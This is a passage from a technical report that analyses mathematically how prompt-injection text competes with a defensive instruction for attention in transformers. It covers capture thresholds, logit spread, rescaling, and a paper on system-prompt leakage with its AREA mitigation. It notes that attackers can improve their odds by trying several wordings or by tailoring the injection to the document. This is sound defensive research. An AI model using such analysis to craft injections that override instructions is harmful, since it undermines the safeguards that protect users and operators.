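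The paper then traces the difference through one attention layer. The two groups' incoming vectors were about equally large, and their keys differed only slightly. A clear difference first appeared in the logits and grew much larger after softmax. The paper attributes this to the model's query vector, which reflects what the user has just asked for and so matches the keys of the user's message better than those of a standing prohibition. Position may also contribute, since the user's message comes after the defensive instruction and is nearer to the answer.

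The paper's mathematical argument divides each group's tokens into those with negative logits and those with logits of zero or more. Let A be the number of tokens in the attacker's query, ρ_A the fraction of them with non-negative logits, and μ_A the average of those logits. D, ρ_D and μ_D are the same quantities for the defensive instruction. The argument makes two assumptions:

- Every negative logit is at or below −γ, for some positive γ.
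- Every non-negative logit is at or below a maximum M.

Under the first assumption, the negative tokens in the attacker's query weigh at most exp(−(μ_A + γ))/ρ_A times as much as the non-negative ones. If γ is large enough, they can be ignored. The non-negative tokens have a total weight of at least A·ρ_A·exp(μ_A), because the average of exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average, and at most A·ρ_A·exp(M). The paper uses the lower limit as an estimate for both groups and arrives at

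query's share / instruction's share ≈ [A·ρ_A / (D·ρ_D)] · exp(μ_A − μ_D)

This has the same form as the ratio derived above, but uses only the tokens with non-negative logits to represent each group. The attacker gains when more of the injected tokens have non-negative logits and when those logits are higher. The measured values come from successful attacks. The last column of this table is calculated from those values for groups of equal length and does not appear in the paper.

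| Model | Non-negative logits, query | Non-negative logits, instruction | Their average, query | Their average, instruction | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.335 | 0.242 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.727 | 0.631 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.7% | 5.8% | 0.616 | 0.523 | 1.6 |

The predicted ratios are too small to explain the drift. A ratio of 1.2 leaves the defensive instruction with 45% of the two groups' combined attention, whereas in the paper's example of a successful attack on Llama 2, the instruction receives almost none. The average logits differ by less than 0.1, and exponentiating that difference multiplies the ratio by only about 1.1. For one group to receive ten times as much attention as another of equal length, their effective logits must differ by 2.3.

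Ignoring the negative logits is also questionable when they make up more than 90% of all logits. The paper's bound guarantees that their combined weight stays below a tenth of the non-negative tokens' weight only if γ is at least about 4 to 6, depending on the model and the group. No logit could then lie between −4 and 0, which would be strange in a real distribution. Zero also has no special meaning in softmax, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the attention weights unchanged.

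More likely, a few tokens in the attacker's query have very high logits in a few heads, which could dominate the sum of exponentials but barely change the average. The paper's count of the most-attended tokens fits this explanation. Among the one, three, five, seven and nine tokens that received the most attention at the start of the answer, the attacker's query had a larger share in successful attacks than in failed ones, most clearly on Llama 2. The drift is therefore better supported than the paper's derivation of its size.

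The paper's mitigation, AREA, places eight trained vectors after the defensive instruction to increase the attention that instruction receives relative to the user's message and to make the model refuse. On Llama 3.1, the average leakage score, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 6.14 with the defensive instruction alone to 1.40 with AREA.

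## When the competing logits vary

The threshold for absolute capture depends on both the number of competing logits and their spread. The simplest way to include the spread is to treat the logits as random variables.

### A threshold for random logits

Suppose the n competing logits are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and one injected token has logit Δ. It gets half of the attention when exp(Δ) equals the sum of the competitors' exponentials:

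Δ* = log[exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_n)]

For a normal distribution, the average of exp(e) is exp(σ²/2). If the sum is close to n times this average, the effective competing logit is σ²/2 and

Δ* ≈ log n + σ²/2

The sum stays close to n times the average only if the context contains enough high-logit tokens. Most logits lie near 0, but those near σ² contribute most to the average, because multiplying the normal density by exp(e) moves its peak from 0 to σ². The largest of n draws is about σ√(2 log n). As long as σ is below √(2 log n), this maximum lies above σ², and many tokens have logits in the region that matters. When σ is larger, a typical context has no token with a logit as high as σ², so the average includes contributions from tokens that aren't there. A few extreme competitors then supply most of the sum, and the threshold is roughly the highest competing logit:

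Δ* ≈ σ√(2 log n)

| Competing tokens (n) | √(2 log n) | Δ* at σ = 1 | Δ* at σ = 2 | Δ* at σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 22.3 |
| 8,000 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 25.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 28.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 15.8 | 31.5 |

The formulas are accurate for σ = 1 and σ = 2, where the sum hardly differs between contexts (by about 2% at n = 100,000 and σ = 2). For σ = 6 they are only rough. The largest of 100,000 draws is typically 4.35σ, not the 4.80σ the formula assumes, and a direct estimate of the typical threshold is near 27, compared with 28.8 from the formula. The threshold also differs by a logit or more between contexts because it depends on a few tokens.

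The spread σ also determines how many tokens share the attention. Mudarisov and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed logits in long contexts, 90% of the attention goes to 61% of the tokens at σ = 1, 24% at σ = 2 and 4% at σ = 3. These fractions don't change with length if σ stays the same. The researchers warn that the result can fail if logits spread further apart in longer texts, or if a fixed set of positions keeps its share of the attention, as a sink might.

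### The random energy model

The threshold has two formulas because of a phase transition that physicists have studied since the early 1980s. Bernard Derrida's random energy model describes a system with about exp(N) possible states, whose energies are independent normal draws with variance proportional to N. The probability of each state is an exponential of its energy divided by the sum of all the exponentials, as in softmax. As the temperature falls below a critical value, the probability goes from being spread over an enormous number of states to being concentrated mostly in a few of the lowest-energy ones.

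In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) apply this model to attention. Each token is a state and each query has its own system, so n = exp(N). The variance of the logits must then be proportional to N = log n, and they write σ = b√(log n) with a constant b. For tokens with unit-length, nearly orthogonal vectors, the transition occurs at b = √2, or σ = √(2 log n). They calculate that the expected logarithm of the softmax total is (1 + b²/2) log n below the transition and b√2 log n above it. Substituting b = σ/√(log n) gives the two formulas for Δ*. Their model has no injected token, so interpreting these formulas as capture thresholds is this report's derivation.

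The sum of the squared attention shares measures how concentrated attention is. In the limit of long contexts, this sum is zero below the transition and 1 − √(2 log n)/σ above it. With σ = 6 and 100,000 tokens, it would be about 0.20, the same as if five tokens shared all the attention equally.

Giorlandino and Goldt studied how large a transformer's initial random weights should be. BERT-style models that started above the transition failed to train on a collection of simple stories, because each query attended to a few arbitrary tokens. The default initial weights in a widely used software library gave b ≈ 0.02, far below the transition. Training changes the weights, so the theory doesn't predict σ for a trained head.

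At finite length the transition is gradual, and fluctuations in the softmax total become non-normal at half the critical spread (σ = 2.4 for 100,000 tokens). If the token vectors have an average cosine similarity of c, the critical b rises to √(2/(1−c)), because the tokens share part of the variation in their logits, and that part doesn't separate them. At c = 0.5, the critical σ for 100,000 tokens is 6.8 instead of 4.8.

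### Are trained models' logits normally distributed?

A logit is a sum of products of query and key entries, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) compares the logits in each layer of a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a normal distribution, using a 454-token Wikipedia passage and leaving out the first token because it is a sink. The paper presents the comparison as support for assuming that logits are normally distributed.

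This is limited evidence for the threshold, which depends on the upper tail. The logits that matter most are near σ², or σ standard deviations above the mean. About one token in 44 lies at least that far out at σ = 2, but only about one in 32,000 does at σ = 4, so a single query over 454 tokens would almost never include one. The comparison also combines all the heads in a layer, which can hide differences between them.

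*Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) reports that in a head of the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a few dimensions contributed much more to the dot products of queries and keys than they would in normally distributed random vectors of the same size. GPT-2 showed the same tendency, spread over more dimensions. This is a reason to doubt that the logits are normally distributed, since a sum dominated by a few terms need not be close to normal.

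The threshold would grow faster with context length if the competing logits had heavier tails. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (2025) analyses random values whose density falls as a power, (1 + |x|)^(−k), and shows that the output of attention then need not converge as the context grows. The largest of n such values grows in proportion to n^(1/(k−1)). If competing logits had this tail with k = 4, a context a thousand times longer would raise the threshold about tenfold, whereas with σ = 1 in the table it roughly doubles. The lengths of the query and key vectors bound real logits, so the tail can't continue indefinitely, but logits could follow it over the range that matters.

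### The probability of capture

The same injected text has different logits in different heads, and different texts have different logits in the same head. Suppose its advantage Δ over the average competing logit is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If σ is small enough for the threshold to be nearly constant, the probability of absolute capture is

P = Φ((μ − Δ*)/τ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Absolute capture is "likely" if P is more than one half, which requires the mean advantage to exceed the threshold.

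The table uses μ = 10, τ = 2 and σ = 1, which are illustrative values rather than measurements. The last column assumes that all 20 injected tokens have the same advantage within each case.

| Competing tokens (n) | Δ* for one injected token | Probability, k = 1 | Probability, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.5 | 60% | 96% |
| 128,000 | 12.3 | 13% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.3 | 1.5% | 25% |

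A single injected token stops being likely to capture attention at about 13,400 competing tokens, where log n + ½ reaches 10. The probability of capture declines gradually because the advantage varies so much. The context must grow by a factor of 168 to lower the probability from 90% to 10%, whereas a factor of 13 would be enough with τ = 1.

A probability of 13% can arise in different ways. If the advantage varies only between heads, the injection captures the same 13% of heads on every prompt, but if it varies only between prompts, the injection captures every head on 13% of prompts and none on the rest. The model might behave quite differently in the two cases, so anyone measuring P should report both kinds of variation.

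The probability of relative capture doesn't depend on n or σ as long as the filler cancels. If the injection's logit exceeds the instruction's by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, a 20-token injection gets more attention than a 50-token instruction in about 71% of cases at any context length.

### Counting the close competitors

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, take one query's logits as given, without assuming any distribution, and count how many tokens have logits close to the highest. If an injected token has the highest logit, this count determines whether that token achieves absolute capture.

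Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose logits are within t of the highest, including the top token itself. All logits are multiplied by an inverse temperature β, which is 1 in ordinary attention and makes attention sharper when it is larger. The top token's share is 1/Z, where Z adds up exp(−β·gap) over all tokens and the gap is a token's distance below the top. Grouping tokens by their gaps gives

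Z = β ∫₀^∞ exp(−βt) N(t) dt

As t increases, N(t) grows and exp(−βt) shrinks. Hayase and Karakida summarise the growth of N(t) by a single rate:

Λ = the largest value of log N(t)/t over all t > 0

Λ is the smallest rate for which N(t) never exceeds exp(Λt). The two are equal at some gap g, called a contact gap.

Their theorem concerns a sequence of ever longer contexts. If β/Λ tends to zero, the difference between the two largest attention shares also tends to zero. If β/Λ grows without limit, the top token's share tends to one.

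The first half of the proof uses the tokens within the contact gap. There are exp(Λg) of them, and each adds at least exp(−βg) to Z, so Z is at least exp((Λ − β)g). If η is the gap between the top two tokens, their shares differ by [1 − exp(−βη)]/Z. The numerator is at most βη, which is at most βg. Let s = β/Λ and x = Λg. Then the difference is at most s·x·exp(−(1−s)x). When s is below one half, this is at most s·x·exp(−x/2), which never exceeds 2s/e, so the difference goes to zero as s does.

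For the second half, substituting N(t) ≤ exp(Λt) into the integral gives Z ≤ β/(β − Λ) whenever β > Λ. The top token's share is therefore at least 1 − Λ/β, which tends to one. Hayase and Karakida use a similar bound to show that the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how widely they spread, tends to zero.

The bound on Z also gives a condition for capture at any finite length, although the paper doesn't state it. With β = 1, the top token gets at least half of the attention whenever Λ is at most ½. This condition is stricter than necessary. With n equal competitors at a gap Δ, Λ is log(n + 1)/Δ, so the condition requires a gap of at least 2·log(n + 1), about twice the actual threshold.

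A small group of close competitors can determine Λ. Suppose an injected token has the highest logit, 19 tokens of a related sentence are 2 logits below it, and the other 99,980 tokens are 12 below it. Then log N(t)/t is log(20)/2 = 1.50 at the first gap and log(100,000)/12 = 0.96 at the second, so Λ is 1.50. The injected token gets 24% of the attention, but would get 62% without the 19 close competitors.

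If r ≥ 2 tokens tie for the highest logit, Λ is infinite and each tied token gets at most 1/r of the attention at any inverse temperature. This limit doesn't protect the instruction if all the tied tokens belong to the injection, because capture depends on their combined share.

Hayase and Karakida also calculated these quantities from the logits of trained models. In Qwen-7B-Chat, on texts longer than its training window, Λ grew roughly as (log n)^1.7 to (log n)^2.3. In a GPT model with 124 million parameters, it grew as (log n)^0.5 to (log n)^0.7. The number of tokens within the contact gap didn't grow with length in Qwen, so a few close competitors set the critical scale there. These figures exclude the 3% to 9% of queries that had exact ties, and each comes from a fit to only four or six context lengths. Hayase and Karakida treat the logits as given and don't explain why the two models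 differ.

### Random keys on a sphere

In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the keys instead of the logits. They model the keys as independent random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions. A token's logit is β times the cosine of the angle between its key and a fixed query, so a key that points exactly along the query has the highest possible logit, β. Longer contexts contain keys closer to the query, so the highest competing logits get closer to that of the best match.

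The critical β follows from counting these rivals. Call T = 1 − cosine a key's distance from the query. Tokens have comparable weights if their distances differ by no more than about 1/β. For small t, the probability that a random key lies within distance t is proportional to t^((d−1)/2), so the expected number of keys within 1/β is proportional to n·β^(−(d−1)/2). This number stays constant as n grows if β is proportional to

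n^(2/(d−1))

Bruno and colleagues prove that attention behaves in three different ways, depending on how β grows:

- If β grows more slowly than n^(2/(d−1)), more and more keys compete near the query and every individual share tends to zero.
- If β grows in proportion to n^(2/(d−1)), a few of the nearest keys keep substantial shares, whose sizes remain random however long the context is.
- If β grows faster than n^(2/(d−1)), the nearest key takes all the attention.

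In simulations with evenly spread keys in five dimensions, where the critical β grows as √n, the transition occurred where the theory places it. The proofs also allow rotary positional encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and short-range dependence between tokens. Neither changes the exponent, provided that close matches to the query don't cluster.

The model has no injected token, but adding one shows how geometry can limit an attacker. If the injected key points exactly along the query, which is the best possible match, the other keys in five dimensions have an expected total weight of about 1.5·n/β² relative to it. Against 100,000 competitors, the injected token gets only about 6% of the attention at β = 100 and reaches half at β ≈ 390. An attacker who controls only the text can't raise β, so no choice of words would achieve absolute capture in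 such a head.

Real heads probably don't have this geometry. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) examined 5,888 heads in 16 trained models, with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, and found that key lengths were spread fairly evenly across positions. This fits the assumption of equal lengths, but the result also depends on the keys' directions and on the dimension d. In five dimensions, about one random key in 140 has a cosine of at least 0.9 with a given query. In 64 dimensions, the size of the heads in Hayase and Karakida's GPT model, about one in 10²⁴ does, and the best match among 100,000 random keys has a cosine of only about 0.5.

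If the keys spread evenly over 64 dimensions, therefore, no real context would be long enough for the n^(2/(d−1)) law to hold. Their cosines would be nearly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 1/8, so the Gaussian threshold would be the better guide. But real keys may lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. Bruno and colleagues show that d then refers to that lower dimension. The law could therefore apply at realistic context lengths.

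### Why the scaling laws differ

The models all use the same softmax, but the rate at which β must grow for one token to stand out is different in each, because they differ in how many competitors are just below the top. In the table, the gap between equal competitors and the top token is 1, the normal logits have a standard deviation of 1 before multiplication by β, and the rate for the sphere omits constant factors.

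| Competing tokens | Critical β | At n = 1,000 | At n = 1,000,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal logits, fixed gap below the top | log n | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2 times |
| Independent normal logits | √(2 log n) | 3.7 | 5.3 | 1.4 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 5 | √n | 32 | 1,000 | 32 times |

When the competing logits are equal, adding tokens increases only their number, and β must grow enough for the top token's fixed lead to outweigh log n. Normally distributed logits have no upper limit, so the highest keeps rising as the context grows and stays well above most of the others. A smaller increase in β is then enough to separate it. On a low-dimensional sphere, the cosine can't exceed 1 and adding keys puts more cosines just below that limit, so β has to grow much faster.

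Hayase and Karakida's Λ gives the critical growth rate in all three cases, since N(t) counts exactly these close competitors. Bruno and colleagues likewise attribute the different laws to the geometry of the competing scores rather than to disagreement between the models. Whether a trained model should use a β that grows with length is a separate question that experiments can test.

The critical β concerns whichever random competitor has the largest logit, and a normal distribution makes that token easier to separate from the rest. This doesn't help an injected token with a given logit advantage, because the rising maximum belongs to a competitor. A larger spread in the competing logits makes the strongest random token stand out more and raises the threshold the injected token must reach.

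### Correlated and duplicated competitors

Real documents contain related sentences and repeated passages, so their tokens' logits aren't independent. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) separates the effect of making existing competitors more alike from the effect of adding copies. Its model has one relevant item and many distractors in clusters of equal size. Each distractor's logit is the sum of a random part shared by its cluster and a random part of its own. A higher correlation r makes the shared part larger and the individual part smaller, without changing the distribution of any single logit.

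Park proves that raising the correlation r at a fixed number of tokens never increases the expected logarithm of the distractors' total weight, and so never makes capture harder on that measure. The average total weight doesn't change, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on correlation. But correlated tokens reach high logits together, which concentrates the extreme weight in fewer contexts. A typical context then has less competing weight, and the logarithm reflects this because it gives less influence to the few contexts with very large totals. Adding a copy of an existing token, by contrast, always increases the softmax total.

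The two effects appear together if Park's limiting formulas are converted to thresholds for one injected token:

| Competing tokens | Δ* at σ = 2 | Δ* at σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent tokens | 8.9 | 22.3 |
| The same 1,000 tokens, 100 copies of each | 13.5 | 26.9 |
| 100,000 tokens in 1,000 clusters, r = 0.9 | 13.5 | 27.6 |
| 100,000 independent tokens | 13.5 | 28.8 |

Copying every token 100 times raises the threshold by log 100, or 4.6 logits, whether σ is 2 or 6. At σ = 6, the copies compete less strongly than 100,000 independent tokens would, because independent tokens have more chances of an extreme logit. At σ = 2, extreme logits hardly matter, so the correlation between copies makes no difference in the limit.

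Park also compares two ways of adjusting for groups of related tokens. Count correction divides each token's weight by the size of its group, which is the same as subtracting log m from the logits in a group of m tokens. Averaging gives the group one weight, based on its mean logit. Count correction removes the advantage of having more tokens but keeps the effect of unusually high individual logits, while averaging suppresses both.

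An experiment on BANKING77, a public dataset of banking questions, shows the difference on learned sentence vectors. Each context held one relevant sentence and distractors for 76 other customer intents. With one sentence per intent, the relevant sentence got 37.9% of the weight. When 38 of the other intents had eight exact copies each, it got 28.8%, and either count correction or averaging restored it to 37.9%. With eight different sentences in place of each set of copies, it got 23.4% with ordinary softmax, 34.2% with count correction and 44.0% with averaging. Park chose a separate inverse temperature for each method, so these results don't compare the methods at a single fixed temperature.

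Averaging can also nearly eliminate the relevant share. When Park put three distractors into the relevant sentence's group, that share fell to 0.5% with averaging, compared with 24.3% with count correction. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text grouped with the instruction could weaken the instruction in the same way. Both adjustments require knowing which tokens belong together, and Park took the groups from the dataset's labels.

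### Applying these models to an injection

Giorlandino and Goldt study untrained networks, Hayase and Karakida study whichever token comes first, Bruno and colleagues study random keys, and Park studies the retrieval of a relevant item planted among distractors. None of them studies an attack. Substituting an injected token for Park's relevant item is this report's own derivation. The algebra is the same because softmax uses only the logits, but the assumptions about those logits may fail when someone chooses the text deliberately.

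An attacker can test several wordings and keep the best, so Δ can be the best of several draws. In the earlier example, one injected token had a 13% probability of capture against 128,000 competing tokens. If that variation came from the wording and the attacker could try ten independent versions, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 75%. Trying more versions doesn't change the threshold. Park's result allows the planted item's logit to depend on the distractors, so it also covers an attacker who reads the document first and adapts the injection to it.

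A model with fixed competing logits doesn't cover an injection that changes them by altering the query or later tokens' keys. Park notes that a learned query that depends on the keys may not produce the assumed distribution. An injection could then lower the instruction's logits and raise its own, and the model would underestimate how much attention the injection captures.

Dependence between keys affects some of these results more than others. Hayase and Karakida's theorem does not assume independence, because it starts from the actual logits. The formula log n + σ²/2 can remain accurate under substantial correlation when σ is small, as Park's thresholds at σ = 2 suggest, but a component shared by the whole document would move all the competing logits together, so the threshold would vary between documents. Bruno and colleagues' proof assumes that tokens more than a fixed distance apart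 are independent, which is unrealistic for a document that keeps returning to the same subject.

Anyone with access to a model's logits can check the Gaussian formula. For each head and query, the effective competing logit should exceed the average competing logit by σ²/2. Both quantities exclude the sink and the instruction, which are counted separately. If the measured excess is larger, the upper tail is heavier than a Gaussian's and the formula underestimates the threshold. Repeating the measurement at several context lengths would show whether σ stays constant, as the examples here assume.

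## Whether the logit advantage can keep pace with a growing context

An injected token keeps its share of attention only if its logit advantage grows by about 0.69 each time the context doubles. Whether the advantage can grow that much depends on how far apart a head's logits can be, which the model's weights limit, and on whether the model rescales its logits as the context gets longer.

### Why bounded logits disperse attention

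Veličković and colleagues prove that no token can keep a fixed share of attention in an ever longer text if the logits stay within fixed limits. Suppose a head's query sees N tokens, whose logits all lie between m and M. The difference δ = M − m is the spread. The exponential of any one token's logit is at most exp(M), and the softmax total is at least N·exp(m), so

share ≤ exp(M) / [N·exp(m)] = exp(δ)/N

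Exchanging the two limits gives a lower bound of exp(−δ)/N. If δ stays fixed while N grows, both bounds shrink as 1/N, and so does every token's share, which is called dispersion. A single token can't hold half of the attention once N exceeds 2·exp(δ), and k tokens together can't once N exceeds 2k·exp(δ).

A theorem in the same paper shows that such limits hold for whole transformers. The input vectors come from a finite vocabulary, so they lie in a bounded region. A feedforward layer applies a continuous function to each token separately, so it maps a closed, bounded region to another one. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which stays within their convex hull however many tokens there are. Queries and keys in every layer therefore have bounds that don't depend on the length of the text, and so do their dot products. For any ε > 0, there is a length at which every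 token gets less than a share ε of the attention.

The theorem assumes continuous layers, heads that attend to the whole text, and a temperature (the number that divides the logits before softmax, normally 1) that stays fixed above zero. It doesn't apply to a head that attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Nor does it apply to a head that uses ALiBi, a positional scheme that subtracts from each logit an amount proportional to the token's distance from the query, because the logits then have no lower limit. If ALiBi subtracts 0.1 per token, the total attention weight of an endless text of otherwise equal tokens is only about 10.5 times that of the nearest token. In such a head, an injection near the end of the text would keep its share of attention as the text grows, while the share of an instruction at the top would shrink exponentially.

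In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) state that for weight matrices of fixed size, softmax attention becomes diluted as the sequence grows and can fail to select a single token. They credit this observation to Hahn (2020) and to Chiang and Cholak (2022). In their own experiments, a model performs a simple memory task. It reads a sequence of 512 symbols that tell it to write a bit, ignore a bit or read the bit it last wrote. They trained transformers on sequences in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and tested them on sequences with 98%, where the relevant bit is often far back. The transformers made occasional errors, while an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time made none in 100 training runs.

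Dilution can't be the only cause, because the transformers also failed on sequences with few "ignore" instructions, where the relevant bit is close by. Training methods that sharpened the attention reduced the errors about tenfold but never eliminated them.

### How far apart real logits lie

The length at which dispersion starts to matter depends on the spread, so the theorem doesn't specify it. Veličković and colleagues gave about 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two open-weight models from Google, and recorded the spread in every attention head. It averaged 5.69 in the 2B model, with a range of 2.28 to 14.78, and 5.82 in the 7B model, with a range of 0.09 to 32.74.

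A token's share is largest when it alone has the top logit and all the others have the lowest, which makes the share exp(δ)/[exp(δ) + N − 1]. The table uses this formula, and its equivalent for 20 tokens, to convert the spreads in Gemma 2B into upper limits. The limits for the two longer lengths are calculated as if the spread stayed the same.

| Spread | Tokens at the top logit | Limit at 4,000 tokens | Limit at 128,000 tokens | Limit at 1,000,000 tokens |
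|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 (average) | 1 | 6.9% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 5.69 (average) | 20 | 59.8% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| 14.78 (largest) | 1 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 72.4% |
| 14.78 (largest) | 20 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 98.1% |

Absolute capture therefore depends heavily on the head. With the average spread, one injected token can't get close to half of the attention even in a context of 4,000 tokens, although twenty could. With the largest spread, one could still hold most of the attention in a context of a million tokens. Attention must disperse as the context grows without limit, but some heads can be sharp enough that this happens only at context lengths beyond what today's models accept.

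The actual shares should be well below these limits, because the other tokens don't all have the lowest possible logit. If the token with the top logit is an attention sink, an injected token also has to compete with it for attention. However, both models date from 2024, and the measurements come from one harmless piece of code. An attacker's text could contain a token with a higher logit than any in that code.

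The spread may also grow with length, since a longer text has more chances of an extreme logit. For N independent normal logits with standard deviation σ, the spread is roughly 2σ√(2 log N). By this estimate, a head with a spread of 5.69 at 4,000 tokens would have a spread of about 7.3 at a million. The spread would increase by about 1.7 while log N increases by 5.5, so the limit on one token's share would still fall, to about 0.15%.

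The weights limit the spread, δ, whatever the text contains. Veličković and colleagues show that δ is at most twice the product of four numbers: the length of the query token's vector, the length of the longest other token vector, and the greatest factors by which the query and key matrices can each stretch a vector. Many models normalise token vectors just before attention, which fixes their lengths, so the limit depends only on the two matrices. A head can be sharp only if training has made these matrices large. Veličković and colleagues suggest that training may stop increasing the spread once attention is sharp, because there is little left to learn from increasing it further.

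They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The head attended sharply to the largest item in small sets but spread its attention in large ones. Lowering the temperature when attention was too spread out raised accuracy to only 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384.

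### Multiplying the logits by log n

A model can also multiply its logits by a factor that grows with the context, instead of relying on a few very sharp heads. Suppose a head multiplies every logit by s·log n, where s is a constant, and let g be the injected tokens' lead before this multiplication. Their logit advantage is then s·g·log n, and the log-odds are (s·g − 1)·log n + log k. As in the earlier case, the advantage is measured in units of log n, and s·g is the number of units. For a single injected token, absolute capture therefore begins at s·g = 1 at every length. The token's share of attention rises with length when s·g is above 1 and falls with length when s·g is below 1.

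| Competing tokens (n) | s·g = 1.2, k = 1 | s·g = 0.8, k = 1 | s·g = 0.8, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 83.4% |
| 8,000 | 85.8% | 14.2% | 76.8% |
| 128,000 | 91.3% | 8.7% | 65.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 55.8% |

Without rescaling, a logit advantage that is more than enough at 1,000 tokens has almost no effect at a million. With rescaling, a token with a large enough raw gap gains attention as the text grows. A longer injection needs a smaller gap, but this benefit shrinks as the context grows. To get half of the attention, twenty injected tokens need an s·g of 0.57 against 1,000 competitors and 0.78 against a million.

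Several methods use such a factor. Scalable-Softmax (SSMax), which Ken Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies the logits by s·log n and lets each head learn its own s. The Qwen models apply a factor of log n / log n_train to texts longer than the training window of n_train tokens. This factor is 1 at the training length and keeps the threshold constant beyond it. With a window of 8,192 tokens, a single injected token needs a lead of about 9.0 before rescaling, whether the text has 8,192 tokens or a million. YaRN, a method for extending a trained model's context window, multiplies both queries and keys by a factor that grows with log n, so the logits grow roughly as (log n)².

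*Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical proof for log n scaling in a simplified model of attention. The model has no query, key or value matrices, every token vector has length one, and any two different tokens have the same cosine similarity ρ. With logits scaled by β, a token's logit is β with itself and ρβ with every other token.

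With β = γ·log n, the token's own weight is n^γ, and the others together weigh about n^(1+γρ). If γ is less than 1/(1 − ρ), the others outweigh it, and attention returns nearly the same average for every token. If γ is larger, each token attends almost only to itself, so the layer changes almost nothing. At the boundary, a token gives about half of its attention to itself. The raw gap here is 1 − ρ, so this boundary is the condition s·g = 1, with the query's own token in place of the injected one.

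Chen and colleagues consider both extremes failures because tokens exchange useful information only in the range between them. They also find that below that same boundary, the gradients a model learns from vanish in the attention layer, while above it they remain. The proof also covers tokens whose similarities vary between two fixed values. In that case, attention in the range between the extremes can concentrate on a small group of related tokens.

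The result depends on the gap between the best match and the other tokens staying constant as the text gets longer, as Chen and colleagues stress. They present the result as justifying both Qwen's rule and YaRN. But they list YaRN's factor as (log n)², which in their model would eventually push attention past the boundary. The proof therefore supports Qwen's rule better than it supports YaRN.

### Experiments in which log n was not the best factor

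Hayase and Karakida tested the rule on Qwen-7B-Chat, which has a training window of 8,192 tokens. They multiplied its logits by (log n / log n_train)^ξ, varied the power ξ, and measured perplexity on books and mathematical papers. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the text better. Qwen's own rule uses ξ = 1, but perplexity was lowest at ξ = 2.5 with a context of 16,384 tokens and at ξ = 2 with 32,768.

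The power strongly affects the capture threshold. The next table shows the logit lead that one injected token needs, before rescaling, to take half of the attention from n equal competitors. These values are calculated by dividing log n by the rescaling factor, not measured in the experiment.

| Competing tokens (n) | No rescaling | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 (Qwen's rule) | ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
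| 16,384 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| 32,768 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 131,072 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 6.9 |

At ξ = 2, the threshold for capturing a head falls as the text gets longer. A token too weak to capture a head at 8,192 tokens could do so at 131,072 with the same raw lead.

The experiment shows that Qwen benefits from somewhat sharper attention than its own rule provides, but it is weak evidence for any particular formula for how sharpening should grow with context length. At 32,768 tokens, log n is only 15% larger than at the training length, so ξ = 1 multiplies the logits by 1.15 and ξ = 2 by 1.33. Many other formulas would give similar factors over such a short range. Hayase and Karakida also adjusted the positional encoding for each context length, and part of the extra sharpening may compensate for that. Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, so the ξ that minimises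 it may not be the one that best preserves attention to a single important sentence.

Their second experiment instead favored growth slower than log n. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model and let it learn a separate inverse temperature for each context length up to 1,024. The learned values grew roughly as (log n)^0.4 to (log n)^0.5. SSMax was motivated by the same kind of experiment, and Hayase and Karakida conclude that log n isn't the best choice even in that setting. However, the original SSMax analysis fitted a straight line in log n plus a constant, while Hayase and Karakida's fit had no constant. Over the range they fitted, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, log n grows by only two thirds, and a line in log n with a large positive constant can look much like a power of log n below 1.

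In both models, the best power was within about 0.3 of the rate at which Λ, the paper's measure of close competitors, grew with context length. This supports the paper's argument that the right factor depends on a model's own logits and that no single law holds for all transformers.

A single scaling rule may not hold for all the heads in one model. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained a 120-million-parameter transformer in which every head learned its own scaling. The learned curves differed greatly between heads, and a constant plus a multiple of log n fitted many of them poorly. An injection with the same logit advantage before scaling in every head could therefore gain attention in some heads and lose it in others as the context grows.

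### Attention without softmax

Dispersion occurs because softmax gives every token some weight, and thousands of tiny weights add up. α-entmax avoids this by giving weak tokens exactly zero. Vasylenko and colleagues define token i's share as

share = [(α − 1)·eᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α−1))

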